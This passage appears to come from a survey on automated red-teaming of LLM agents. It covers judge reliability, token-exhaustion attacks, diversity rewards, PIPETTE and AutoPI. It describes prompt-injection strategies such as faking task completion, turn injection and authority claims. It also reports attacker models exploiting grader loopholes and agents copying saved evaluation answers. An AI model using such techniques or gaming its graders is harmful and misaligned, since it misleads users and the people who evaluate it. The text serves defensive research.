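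In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) scored the same runs with automatic checks and with a judge. They tested 19 models against 56 kinds of attack, planted in the files, terminal output and other material that command-line agents read while working. The average attack success rate was 15.4% according to programs that inspected each agent's environment, and 19.6% according to a judge that read the full trajectories. The judge was instructed not to count an attack as successful if the agent only noticed or quoted the injection. The judge's rate could be higher because the programs missed partial harm, because the judge raised false alarms, or both.

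A score of zero doesn't always mean that the agent resisted the attack. In *Render Before Reading*, no attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 under AgentDojo's default system prompt, but the trajectories showed that the agent often put off financial actions when details were missing. The researchers switched to a prompt that told the agent it had enough information to act, so that they wouldn't mistake hesitation for security.

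A more serious problem is that the check misses harms nobody specified. If a draft invitation makes the office assistant delete the day's appointments or send them to the wrong colleague, the check still returns 0 and the search discards the draft, because the check only tests whether a greeting was sent to the stranger's address. The tester can add more checks, but only for harms they have already thought of, and a search is most useful for finding unexpected ones.

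Automatic checks can also count an attack as successful when it isn't. In one of GPT-Red's training scenarios, the system prompt banned emojis, symbols and pictograms, and a program enforced the ban. An attacker asked for the reply in Chinese, and the program counted the reply as a violation. Wallace and colleagues say their attacker models often exploited ambiguous edge cases like this. Because a program makes the same mistake every time, an attacker that finds one can keep earning rewards from it until somebody reads the attacks.

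### Why graded scores help and mislead

A pass-or-fail check gives every failed attack the same result, so until an attack works, it gives no basis for choosing which attempt to refine. A judge can give partial credit. It might give 1 point out of 10 to a draft invitation that the assistant ignored and 4 to one that led the assistant to mention the greeting, so the search can build on the second. Partial credit also eases the problem of sparse rewards in training.

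But a judge can score only what it sees, and signs of harm can appear without any actual harm. Suppose a third draft leads the assistant to say it has sent the greeting when it never called the email tool, while a fourth gets it to open a new email and stop. A judge that reads only the final reply might give the third draft 9 points and the fourth 5. The search would then keep refining the third draft, raising its scores without bringing the attack any closer to working. Showing the judge the tool calls would prevent this particular mistake.

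The problem is harder with chatbots because they make no tool calls to inspect. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn et al., 2026) cites earlier findings that judges respond more to malicious-sounding language than to real harmful knowledge. Many supposed jailbreaks therefore contain invented or useless instructions, and a search that selects for high scores will tend to collect such jailbreaks.

A judge's errors do more damage when the judge also guides the attack. In *ATTCK-R* (2026), a multi-turn attack on chat models, the judge gives the attacker feedback during the conversation and decides at the end whether the attack succeeded. A false alarm in the third turn can therefore misdirect later turns as well as distort the final result.

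Slingshot's training avoids part of this problem by letting only an automatic check decide whether an attack succeeded. Its judge rates how coherent the attacker's strategy is and detects refusals. The judge's errors can still distort the rewards during training, but they can't inflate the reported success rate.

### Rubrics and token probabilities

A rubric gives the judge a list of criteria, so a tester can see what a high score means. When GPT-Red practises jailbreaks, a rubric measures how close the target's answer comes to the most harmful answer possible for the policy in question. The attacker gets partial credit for a partly harmful answer, but an answer that sounds willing and contains no useful detail should score low. The attacker can exploit gaps in the criteria. If they cover whether an answer contains dangerous instructions but not where the instructions came from, the attacker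 can score well by writing the instructions itself and having the target repeat them.

Token probabilities can distinguish between attacks that all fail. Suppose the harmful tool call has a probability of 0.01% under one draft and 0.1% under another. A pass-or-fail check would need thousands of runs to tell the drafts apart, but the probabilities show the tenfold difference immediately. GPT-Red often receives these probabilities after a query, as does the token-level search that Google DeepMind ran against Gemini.

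This signal rewards particular words, though, regardless of what follows them. GCG, a widely used gradient attack, makes the target more likely to begin its reply by agreeing, but the target can still go on to give a harmless answer. Agents usually reason before they act, so the probability of a tool call depends on reasoning that varies from run to run, and a single run gives only a rough estimate of that probability.

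### Resource cost as a reward

Some attacks aim to make an agent expensive to run. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied a malicious tool server that leads an agent through long series of unnecessary calls but eventually returns the correct result, so the user may notice only the delay or the bill.

Their search solves a constrained problem:

maximise E[C], subject to P(task succeeds) ≥ p_min

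C is the number of tokens the model writes during a run, and p_min is the lowest acceptable success rate on the user's task. Without the constraint, the search could converge on attacks that put the agent in an endless loop, which the user would soon notice.

The method is Monte Carlo tree search with a variant of the UCT rule. Each node is a version of the text that the server shows the agent, and each move makes one small edit. The search first looks for edits that reliably produce repeated calls, and then for edits that make each call longer. It tests new versions on a few runs and gives more runs to those that pass. Every run has a token count, so the search can rank two versions even if neither has much effect yet.

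With the malicious server, Llama-3.3-70B wrote an average of 81,830 tokens per query on one benchmark, compared with 260 normally. It showed the wasteful behaviour and still completed the user's task in 96.2% of cases. With the ordinary server, it completed 98.1% of tasks. Across six models and two benchmarks, token use rose by a factor of about 66 to 658. The largest increase was for Mistral Large, whose average rose from 87 tokens to 57,255.

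A check of the final answer would miss this attack almost entirely, which is a good reason to measure token use separately. Zhou and colleagues ran their tests in a simulator, not on commercial agents, which may limit the number of calls or the budget for a task. The token count also doesn't measure other harms, so an agent that leaks a password in 50 tokens would look safer than one that writes a long but harmless report.

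### When most reported successes are false

Even a small error rate can dominate the results when real successes are rare. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success. The judge catches every real success but also flags 1% of failures. The chance that it flags a given attempt is

0.001 + 0.999 · 0.01 = 0.01099

or about 1.1%. Only 0.1 of those 1.1 percentage points are real, so about 91% of flags are false.

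| Independent attempts | Chance of at least one flag | Chance of at least one real success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 10.5% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 66.9% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63.2% |

A tester who makes up to 100 attempts per case and counts any flag as a success would report a success rate of about 67%, although a real success occurs in fewer than 10% of cases. If the tester stopped at the first flag, they would have a working attack in only about 6% of cases, because that flag has a 9% chance of being real.

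If the target were easy and 20% of attempts succeeded, only about 4% of the same judge's flags would be false. As an agent becomes harder to attack, real successes become rarer while false alarms may stay as common, so a growing share of reported successes is false. Reducing the false alarm rate to 0.1% in the original example would still leave half the flags false.

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent. A search with feedback can lead to more judge errors than this predicts, because it copies and revises whatever the judge flagged. If it finds a style of response that fools the judge half the time, the 1% average no longer applies to its attempts.

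### Which judge errors a search exploits

A search can exploit only the flaws it finds in a judge. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied this in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* by using GRPO to train a small Qwen model on mathematics problems, with a judge's verdict as the only reward. Some judges accepted worthless answers, such as a single opening bracket or the words "Thought process:".

Lyu and colleagues predicted which flaw the model would exploit first by multiplying two numbers that they measured before training:

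exposure = share of responses with the pattern · judge's false positive rate for that pattern

For example, each training step used 256 responses. A pattern that appears in 2% of them and fools the judge 60% of the time earns about 3.1 rewards per step. One that appears in 0.5% and fools the judge 90% of the time earns about 1.2. The first pattern will probably spread sooner, although the second is more likely to fool the judge each time it appears.

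Of 36 main training runs, 12 led the model to exploit the judge. In all 12, the model first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. That pattern also had the highest false positive rate in only six of those runs.

A judge's overall accuracy was a poor predictor of whether the model would exploit it. Of two related judges, the model exploited the more accurate one (97.9%) in all three runs on hard problems and the less accurate one (93.3%) in one of three. The more accurate judge was much more likely to accept the worthless answers the model produced.

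The model exploited its grader only on hard problems. When a model rarely succeeds honestly, a trick that fools the grader is often the only rewarded response in its group of eight, so GRPO gives it a large advantage. On easy problems, several correct answers are rewarded too, which makes the trick's advantage smaller. An attacker facing a well-defended agent also rarely succeeds honestly, so the risk of exploitation should be greatest where testers most need reliable results.

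The experiment covered mathematics, however, and Lyu and colleagues had planted the worthless patterns in the model's earlier training data. Without that step, the model hardly ever produced them, and three control runs showed no exploitation. A red teamer could still use the method by sampling an untrained attacker's attempts, having people check the ones the judge flags, and fixing the most common false alarms before training begins.

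### How judges compare with people

Schwinn and colleagues carried out the largest of these comparisons on optimised attacks. They ran five attacks on four open models, using 100 harmful requests from HarmBench. The attacks included PAIR, GCG, a version of GCG guided by a judge's score, and a form of best-of-N sampling with up to 10,000 attempts per request. A first judge, StrongREJECT, flagged responses that looked harmful, and people then labelled 6,642 of these on a scale from 1 to 5.

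The researchers then tested four other judges on 2,746 of these responses, half of them harmful. On average, the judges did only slightly better than the 50% accuracy expected from guessing. HarmBench's own classifier, for example, was right on 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to plain requests and on 58% of Gemma 27B's. Changing a judge's threshold for harm didn't help much, because its scores barely separated harmful responses from harmless ones.

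The error rate of one half applies only to this sample, which left out everything that StrongREJECT had rejected, including many refusals that are easy to recognise. But a search also discards the responses its judge rejects and reports the rest, so its reported success rate depends on how accurately the judge scores the remaining hard cases. In one comparison, best-of-N sampling had the highest success rate of all the attacks before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

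They also found that people didn't rate responses as more harmful as the attacks progressed. This is weaker evidence against optimisation than it seems. Schwinn and colleagues suggest that attacks may work by overcoming refusals rather than by making answers more harmful. Labelling only the responses that StrongREJECT had flagged probably excluded many refusals, which would hide some of the attacks' progress in overcoming them.

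In *ATTCK-R*, two doctoral students in cybersecurity labelled 300 conversations from the attack. Of three judges, the best was GPT-OSS-20B, with a false positive rate of about 12% and a false negative rate of about 15%. The paper estimates that these errors shift the measured attack success rate by about 2.5 percentage points, but the shift depends on the true rate:

measured rate = 0.85 · true rate + 0.12 · (1 − true rate)

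A true rate of 50% would be measured as 48.5%, because false positives and false negatives nearly cancel. A true rate of 10% would be measured as 19.3%, almost double. The measured rate is within 2.5 points of the true rate only when the true rate is between about 35% and 54%.

Judges seem to do better when they can read what an agent did. *SynChain* (2026), an attack on agents that operate computers, had people assess 100 trajectories without seeing the judge's verdicts. They agreed with the judge on 96, and the other four were false alarms, meaning failed attacks that the judge counted as successes. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.911 (1 is perfect). These figures are possible only if 32 or 64 of the attacks really succeeded, so the judge must have raised false alarms on either 6% or 11% of the failed attacks. Agreement of 96% can therefore come with a false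 alarm rate several times higher than the 1% in the example above.

*MobileWorldSafety* (2026), which tests agents on Android phones, used a judge only for runs that an automatic check couldn't settle. A human expert agreed with the judge on 70 of 76 such runs from two models. Most disagreements were about whether the agent had read the injection before it stopped, rather than whether it had started a risky action. Whether an agent acted may be easier to judge than whether a text is harmful, but neither study shows how accurate its judge would be after a long search for its mistakes.

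Agreement on a small sample can also be misleading. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, describes a judge whose developers adjusted its prompt until it matched human labels 80% of the time on 15 code directories. Agreement was only 51.9% on the full set of 54 repositories. The developers had fitted the judge to the examples they used to check it.

### Confirming a success

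A tester can choose a judge that rarely counts a failed attack as a success, even if it misses some real successes. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) used Llama Guard for jailbreak tests because it had the lowest false positive rate, although GPT-4 agreed with expert labels most often, at 88%. *ASPI* (2026) applies a similar rule to agents. When the evidence conflicts, it counts an attack as successful only if concrete evidence shows that the agent carried out at least part of the attacker's goal. Both choices suit a final measurement better than a search, which may need partial credit to get started.

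Using a different judge for the final result avoids scoring the search with the same judge it has learned to exploit. Jao and Lampinen, for example, used Claude Opus 4.8 to rank conversations and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to score the results. In the example where 91% of flags were false, a second judge with an independent 1% false alarm rate would raise the share of real successes from 9% of all flags to 91% of the flags it confirmed.

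Two judges rarely make independent mistakes, though. If the second judge repeated three quarters of the first one's false alarms, the share of real successes would be only 12%. Schwinn and colleagues found strong overlap of this kind. One judge's accuracy fell as low as 17% on responses that all the other judges had misclassified. Averaging several judges' scores didn't solve the problem, and for some requests nearly all the judges agreed on a verdict that people disagreed with. Two models from the same family, such as Opus and Sonnet, may share even more errors.

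Replaying an attack, as MIRROR does, can rule out a lucky run. But it won't expose a judge's mistake if the target gives a similar answer and the same judge scores it again, so the tester should also use a different scorer.

People can check a sample of the flagged responses and use the result to correct the reported success rate. If they confirm a share p of the flags, and a case has K flagged responses, the chance that at least one is real is

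1 − (1 − p)^K

Averaging this probability over all cases gives the corrected attack success rate. In the example, p is 9%, so a case with one flag has a 9% chance of containing a real success, and a case with ten flags has a 61% chance. Schwinn and colleagues therefore recommend collecting several flagged responses per case instead of stopping at the first. The formula assumes that the flags are independent, so the corrected rate would still be too high if ten flagged responses were versions of the same trick.

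*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) applied this correction to IHO, an attack optimised on a judge's score. IHO's success rates fell, especially against a model with the Circuit Breakers defence, but it still clearly outperformed the method it builds on. An unreliable judge can therefore steer a search towards responses that are actually harmful, even if it overestimates how often the search succeeds.

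The strongest confirmation that an attack on an agent worked usually comes from the environment. A tester can let a judge guide the search, then use an automatic check to see whether the agent sent an email or deleted a file, and have people read the unclear cases. The tester also has to secure the environment. In early experiments described in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, agents with access to the file system found saved results from previous evaluations and copied the expected answers. An attacker with a terminal, such as GPT-Red, could do the same if its tester left the scorer's files where it could read them.

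### Rejecting invalid attacks

An attack that reaches its goal is still worthless as a test if it relies on something no real attacker could do. GPT-Red's training therefore gives no reward to an attack that breaks the scenario's rules. For example, programs and judges can check that a planted tool response matches the real tool's format or stays within a length limit. If the attacker replaces an image that the user's task depends on, the new image must keep the facts needed to complete the task.

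For jailbreaks, Wallace and colleagues added two filters. The first rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden content and ask the target only for a superficial change, such as a translation. The target's answer would score highly on a rubric for harm, but it would give the user no new information. The second rejects messages that don't resemble a plausible user conversation.

Slingshot's penalty for gibberish serves a similar purpose. It applies to messages that repeat characters or phrases, use few distinct word sequences, or compress too easily. It also applies to messages that imitate the labels marking the target's turns. Attackers often did this in a way that made the program parsing the conversation misread it.

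Filters like these can exclude attacks that would work in practice. A real attacker doesn't care whether a message looks natural, and some of AutoInject's most successful suffixes were close to nonsense. Rules about what the attacker can edit reflect a real limit on outsiders, but rules about style may only reflect what the tester expects an attack to look like. To keep style rules from hiding weaknesses, testers can save the rejected attacks and run a sample of them on the agent.

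## Variety in the attacks found, and its effect on defences

A tester can end up with thousands of copies of one attack even if the scorer never makes a mistake. This is a problem for developers who train an agent on the attacks they find, because the agent may learn to resist that attack but remain vulnerable to others.

### Why rewarding success alone narrows the attacks

A reward for success gives the attacker no reason to try a second approach once it has one that works. Suppose the attacker against the office assistant knows two approaches. Presenting the greeting as part of preparing for the meeting works 60% of the time, and pretending that the summary is already finished works 50% of the time. If the attacker presents the greeting as preparation in a share q of its drafts, its average reward is

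0.6q + 0.5(1 − q) = 0.5 + 0.1q

Training an attacker to maximise its success rate can cause mode collapse, in which it uses one approach every time. Suppose the attacker has two approaches and uses the slightly more successful one with probability q. Its expected success rate is highest when q is 1, so training pushes it towards using only that approach. The other approach disappears from the results, even though it is nearly as good and exposes a different weakness.

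In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to reward both success and variety. They trained attacker models about the size of GPT-3.5 to jailbreak GPT-4 Turbo. They measured variety by comparing the attacks' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. A diversity score of 0 means the attacks are practically identical.

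| Attacker | Success rate per attack | Overall diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Trained for success alone | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Trained with an earlier novelty bonus | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Beutel and colleagues' full method | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

Their method starts by having a language model write thousands of different goals, each with a yes-or-no question for judging whether an attack achieved it. For each goal, the attacker then writes a series of attacks and learns after each one whether it worked. From the second attack onwards, it earns a reward for novelty:

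diversity reward = 1 − highest similarity to an earlier attack in the series

Before this comparison, the program removes the part of each embedding that reflects the goal, so what remains mostly reflects style. It multiplies the diversity reward by the reward for success, so an attack that is new but fails receives little reward.

The method also worked for indirect injections, with harmless goals such as getting the model to urge the user to exercise. It succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 2% for the untrained attacker. In the jailbreak tests, however, the attackers mostly did not follow their assigned goals. They produced content that a moderation model flagged, but only 3% of the full method's attacks achieved the specific goal. Beutel and colleagues measured how varied the attacks were, but not whether training on them made a model safer.

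### Variety in wording only

An attacker can earn a diversity reward without finding a new weakness. Beutel and colleagues found that adding arbitrary text to an attack easily raised its diversity score, so they penalised long attacks. The attacker with the earlier novelty bonus wrote prompts that scored as diverse but looked fairly uniform to a human reader.

RL-Hammer's developers had the same problem when they rewarded attacks for sharing few words with each other or having embeddings far from each other. According to He and colleagues' paper on PIPETTE, the attacker kept using the same strategy while changing the capitalisation and wording or adding irrelevant text at the start.

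For example, an attacker could put its invitation to the office assistant in capitals and add a paragraph about parking. A case-sensitive comparison of words would show little overlap with the original, and the parking paragraph would shift the invitation's embedding. But the invitation would still claim that the greeting is part of preparing for the meeting, so an assistant trained to resist the original would learn little from the new version.

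Names and numbers can distort these measures too. Two injections that use the same strategy to reach different goals will contain different email addresses or account numbers, and these details can dominate the comparison. PISmith's entropy bonus also depends only on the choice of individual tokens, not on strategy.

### More broken tasks, weaker defences

He et al. tested whether an attacker that succeeds on more tasks also produces better training data for defences. They ran RL-Hammer and PISmith against two small open models on 560 pairs of user task and attacker task from AgentDyn, a benchmark of shopping, GitHub and everyday tasks. They kept all the successful injections and trained each model to resist them.

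Adversarial training took two forms. Reinforcement learning rewarded the agent for finishing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. Supervised fine-tuning taught it to copy the actions it had taken when no injection was present.

Finally, they attacked the hardened models on 40 AgentDojo cases with the tree search TAP, Nasr and colleagues' evolutionary search (which they call genetic search), and ChatInject, a set of fixed attacks that imitate chat formatting. The table's worst-case rate is the highest of the three attack success rates.

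| Model | Attacker | Training tasks broken | Successful injections | Worst case after reinforcement learning | Worst case after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | RL-Hammer | 33.39% | 4,282 | 27.5% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | PISmith | 68.75% | 7,132 | 47.5% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RL-Hammer | 25.18% | 1,671 | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PISmith | 27.32% | 1,783 | 27.5% | 20.0% |

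On Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke twice as many training tasks as RL-Hammer, but reinforcement learning on PISmith's attacks produced a much weaker defence. PISmith's attacks also produced the weaker defence in both Llama settings, making three of the four settings in total.

However, most of the evidence comes from a single comparison. Each case is worth 2.5 percentage points, so the largest gap, 20 points, is eight cases. The other gaps are one case, two cases, and one case in the opposite direction. If the two sets of results were independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be about 11 points, so even the 20-point gap could be chance. The results are a good reason not to assume that more successes make better training data, but they don't establish that PISmith's attacks are worse.

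A search can take about 250 runs per case, so He and colleagues concentrated on cases in which a fixed attack had already hijacked the undefended Qwen3-4B. The success rates therefore come from a stress test and don't estimate the rate for the whole benchmark. The 40 cases involve only 17 different attacker goals, and all ten Slack cases share the same goal.

### PIPETTE's dictionary of strategies

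He and colleagues suspected that PISmith had applied a few strategies to more tasks. To test this, they needed a way to compare how injections work while ignoring what they ask for. PIPETTE does this by building a dictionary of strategies:

1. A small language model reads each successful injection and explains, without mentioning the particular task, how it redirects the agent. An injection that combines several strategies gets several explanations.
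2. An embedding model turns each explanation into a vector.
3. The program looks for 32 basic vectors, called strategy primitives, that can be combined to reproduce all the explanations.
4. A language model names and describes each primitive, and the program merges near-duplicates.

One primitive in the finished dictionary is to pretend that the user's task is complete and then reset the agent's instructions. Another is to present the attacker's goal as an item on the agent's task list.

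The third step is a standard method called sparse dictionary learning, which solves

min over D and Γ of ½‖X − DΓ‖² + α‖Γ‖₁

X holds the explanations' vectors, D holds the primitives, and Γ records how much of each primitive goes into each explanation. The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises large weights in Γ, so each explanation tends to be built from only a few primitives.

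To check whether a new injection uses a known strategy, the program finds the five primitives that best reconstruct its explanation. A larger language model then rates how completely these primitives account for the way the injection works. This explainability score runs from 0 for an unfamiliar strategy to 1 for a fully familiar one. An old attack with only its capitalisation changed should score near 1.

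He and colleagues then built dictionaries from the attacks that each method had found at successive points in training, and scored how well they explained ChatInject's attacks. With RL-Hammer's attacks, the score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama. With PISmith's, it stayed flat or fell after the first 50 training steps. Both attackers kept finding successful injections, but adding these to the dictionaries did little to help explain ChatInject's attacks.

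### A reward for uncovered strategies

PIPETTE's attacker uses the same score as part of its reward:

coverage reward = attack success · (1 − explainability score)

Here attack success is 1 or 0, so a failed attack earns no coverage reward, however unusual it is. The attacker also earns a reward for success and a small one for correct formatting. The program calculates a separate advantage for each reward, as in GRPO, and then adds the advantages with weights of 1 for success, 0.5 for coverage and 0.25 for formatting.

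Suppose that four drafts in a group of six succeed. Three use a fully familiar strategy and one uses a completely new one. If all six have the correct format, the advantages are:

| Draft | From success | From coverage, after weighting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New strategy, succeeds | 0.71 | 1.12 | 1.83 |
| Familiar strategy, succeeds | 0.71 | −0.22 | 0.48 |
| Fails | −1.41 | −0.22 | −1.64 |

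The new strategy gets almost four times the advantage of the familiar one. If all six drafts succeeded, the success reward would give the attacker no training signal, but the coverage reward could still differ between drafts. The attacker would therefore have an incentive to keep exploring a target it already beats every time.

PIPETTE rebuilds the dictionary every 25 steps. With a fixed dictionary, the attacker could find one unlisted strategy and repeat it for the rest of training. If the dictionary were rebuilt from recent attacks alone, the attacker could return to older strategies that were no longer listed. PIPETTE therefore keeps the old explanations. It adds new ones only when their injections score below 0.5.

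With this reward, the dictionary's score on ChatInject's attacks reached about 0.60 on Qwen3-4B and 0.77 on Llama. PIPETTE's attacker also broke the most training tasks, 70.54% on Qwen3-4B and 41.07% on Llama. Adversarial training on its attacks gave the lowest worst-case rates in all four settings. On Qwen3-4B they were 20.0% with reinforcement learning and 2.5% with fine-tuning, and on Llama they were 10.0% and 5.0%.

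### The cost to ordinary tasks

Fine-tuning usually gave the stronger defence, but it made the agents less useful. Fine-tuning on RL-Hammer's attacks cut the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks that Llama completed from 40.2% to 15.5%, while fine-tuning on PIPETTE's attacks cut it to 29.9%. Some of the apparent resistance may come from this loss, since an agent that is worse at its user's tasks may also be worse at the attacker's.

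PIPETTE's own defence training uses reinforcement learning with two additions. The first rewards the agent for reasoning, before each action, about whether the latest tool result contains instructions and whether every planned tool call serves the user's request. The second rewards or penalises individual tokens, because a single score for the whole run doesn't identify which step was wrong or distinguish an agent that stopped too early from one that obeyed the attacker.

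To score a token, the program asks the model how likely it would be to write that token under two different instructions. One quotes the injection and tells the model to ignore it, and the other quotes it and tells the model to follow it. The token's score is

log(probability when told to ignore / probability when told to follow)

A token that begins an email to the attacker might have a probability of 5% when the model is told to ignore the injection and 50% when it is told to follow it. Its score is then log(0.05/0.5), or about −2.3, so training makes the token less likely. This works only during training, when the developer knows exactly which text is the injection.

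With both additions, Llama completed 41.2% of ordinary tasks, a gain of one task out of 97. Qwen3-4B completed 64.9%, up from 61.9% before any hardening.

He and colleagues then compared the full method with other trained defences on the same 40 cases. The table shows the share of cases that each search broke.

| Model | Defence | TAP | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 7.5% | 17.5% |
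| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta SecAlign | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PIPETTE | 0.0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 40.0% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SecOPD | 15.0% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PIPETTE | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Built-in training only | 50.0% | 92.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | PIPETTE | 5.0% | 10.0% |

Fixed attacks would have missed most of these differences. On Qwen3.6-27B, fixed attacks succeeded about 0.5% of the time against both SecOPD and PIPETTE, but genetic search broke SecOPD in 12 of the 40 cases and PIPETTE in 2.

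Hardening had little effect on the two larger models when no attack was present. Qwen3.6-27B completed 92.8% of ordinary tasks, down from 93.8%, and GPT-OSS-20B also lost one percentage point. Under attack, the share of user tasks that Qwen3.6-27B completed fell from 97.5% to 87.5% with TAP (four fewer cases) and to 90.0% with genetic search (three fewer).

The searches were also fairly weak. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote the attacks without a description of the defence, although having one had helped Nasr and colleagues' search against MELON. PIPETTE also trains its attacker only once, against the original model, so the attacker can't find weaknesses that the hardening creates. Self-play could find those, but He and colleagues warn that an attacker starting afresh against the hardened model might succeed too rarely to learn.

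### Whether variety explains the stronger defence

Besides the coverage reward, PIPETTE's attacker differed from RL-Hammer and PISmith in attacking 12 pairs of tasks at each training step instead of four. Over 250 steps, it made 3,000 visits to the 560 pairs, compared with 1,000 for each of the others. The extra visits could partly explain why it broke more tasks, and they gave the defender examples from more situations.

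The clearest test would be to run PIPETTE's attacker without the coverage reward, changing nothing else, but He and colleagues report ablations only for the defender's training. They acknowledge that they haven't shown low coverage to be the only cause of the gap between successful attacks and strong defences. They also haven't compared their grading model's scores with human judgements.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a June paper from the same group, also argues that variety matters. It introduced RETA, an earlier defence with a similar dictionary, which kept the success rate of each of six adaptive attacks below 10%.

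*AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) describes an experiment from RETA in which adding training attacks made a defence worse. The added attacks clustered around two templates, and the success rate of an unfamiliar kind of attack rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. *AUTOPI* also cites Dabas and colleagues, who kept the size of the training set fixed and found that covering more jailbreak skills made models more robust to unseen attacks. Unlike PIPETTE's comparison, their study controls for the amount of training data, but it concerns jailbreaks rather than injections against agents.

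Training that covers only some kinds of injection can also make a model more vulnerable to others. According to Damianakis and Psounis, Anthropic reports that training Claude Opus 5.5 to recognise injections in tool results left early versions more likely to obey instructions planted in text that a user pastes.

### AutoPI's map of techniques

PIPETTE builds its dictionary from its own attacker's successes, so two testers who use it will get different lists of strategies. Damianakis and Psounis wanted a measure for comparing attackers. Their system, AutoPI, uses a fixed taxonomy called PIAtlas, which sorts injections by how the attacker constructs the text, regardless of what the attacker wants the agent to do or how the text reaches it.

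| What the attacker changes | Examples | Techniques |
|---|---|---|
| How strongly the text reads as an instruction | Overriding earlier instructions | 7 |
| Where the text seems to come from | Imitating structured data | 5 |
| How legible the text is | Encoding, switching language | 8 |
| The reason to comply | Authority, urgency | 7 |
| The imagined situation | Personas, fiction | 4 |
| The form of the response | Demanding a fixed format | 3 |

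The 34 techniques divide into 132 sub-techniques. For each test case, AutoPI first tries a ready-made attack. It then has a language model write one injection for every sub-technique, and revises each failed injection up to three times, using a judge's diagnosis of what went wrong. That allows up to 1 + 132 · 4 = 529 attempts, though AutoPI normally stops at the first success.

Its coverage measure is the share of techniques, or of sub-techniques, with at least one successful injection anywhere in the benchmark. Three separate calls to Claude Opus 5.5 label each injection from its text alone, regardless of what the attacker intended, and a technique normally counts if at least two of the calls find it. The attacker's intent would be an unreliable label because language models often drift from their instructions. Only 73% of the successful injections from the first sweep contained the sub-technique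 that AutoPI had requested.

Damianakis and Psounis used AgentDojo to compare AutoPI with two other attack methods against Qwen3.6-35B. PIMiner collects successful strategies in a library, and Climbing the Hill trains an attacker by reinforcement learning against increasingly strong targets. The table includes a second version of AutoPI, which skips the taxonomy and only revises the ready-made attack.

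| Attacker | Techniques (of 34) | Sub-techniques (of 132) | Cases broken at similar cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made attack | 5 | 5 | 10.4% |
| AutoPI, using the taxonomy | 31 | 78 | 42.9% |
| AutoPI, revising one attack | 20 | 35 | 68.2% |
| PIMiner | 22 | 48 | 57.3% |
| Climbing the Hill | 21 | 38 | 84.1% |

Climbing the Hill broke almost twice as many cases as the taxonomy version of AutoPI but used ten fewer techniques. More than 99% of its successful attacks included a claim of authority. A developer who chose between these attackers by success rate alone would pick Climbing the Hill and get training data in which nearly every example includes a claim of authority.

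AutoPI's lead in coverage shrinks when every attacker contributes the same number of successes. With 98 successes each, AutoPI covers an average of 22.9 techniques, PIMiner 20.4 and Climbing the Hill 16.5. On embedding distance, which doesn't use the taxonomy, AutoPI and PIMiner are about equal under one embedding model, and PIMiner leads under another. But AutoPI leads on both measures in the cases that the ready-made attack can't break.

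The results are less informative about stronger targets. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, AutoPI broke six of 97 cases, PIMiner and Climbing the Hill broke five each, and the ready-made attack alone broke four. AutoPI's successes covered nine techniques and Climbing the Hill's covered seven, but with so few broken cases, one more could change the order.

### What a general search can miss

An adaptive search that is free to use any technique can still miss one that works. Damianakis and Psounis cite an example from Google DeepMind's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, given 150 attempts at each. When the attacker was limited to turn injection, which makes planted text look like part of the conversation's structure, the model withstood it in only 36%.

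The restricted search broke 64% of the scenarios and the general one 40%, although the general attacker could also use turn injection. This can happen when a technique rarely succeeds on any single attempt. If it works on 2% of attempts, 150 attempts have a 95% chance of at least one success. An attacker that divides its 150 attempts evenly among 34 techniques tries each one about four times, which lowers that chance to 8%. Even a search that shifts its attempts towards promising techniques can't identify one from four failures that all score zero.

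Reporting only the general search would therefore overstate the model's robustness. A real attacker needs only one technique that works, so the model is no more robust than its result against the most effective one. Searching separately for each technique would expose weaknesses to particular techniques, but 34 searches of 150 attempts each would take 5,100 runs per scenario.

Damianakis and Psounis also describe results from ASPIRE, a red-teaming system that counts vulnerabilities as distinct if they differ in consequence, method or environment. A search that only refined successful attacks had a success rate of 45.5% and found 24 vulnerabilities, while one that only explored new attacks had a success rate of 40.0% but found 81. The ranking of defences also depended on the measure. PIGuard lowered the success rate the most, but MELON removed more of the vulnerabilities, 18.8% compared with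 12.5% for PIGuard.

### What counts as a distinct attack

All these results depend on how each paper defines "distinct". For Beutel and colleagues, attacks differ if their embeddings are far apart once the goal has been removed. For He and colleagues, a strategy is new if a language model can't explain it with the strategies already in the dictionary. Damianakis and Psounis count an attack as distinct if it has its own entry in PIAtlas, which they also created.

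A learned dictionary can include a strategy that nobody has listed, but its contents depend on the attacker's past successes, the number of primitives, and the small model that writes the explanations. A fixed taxonomy lets researchers compare attackers, but leaves out of the comparison any technique it doesn't contain. MAP-Elites grids have the same limitation.

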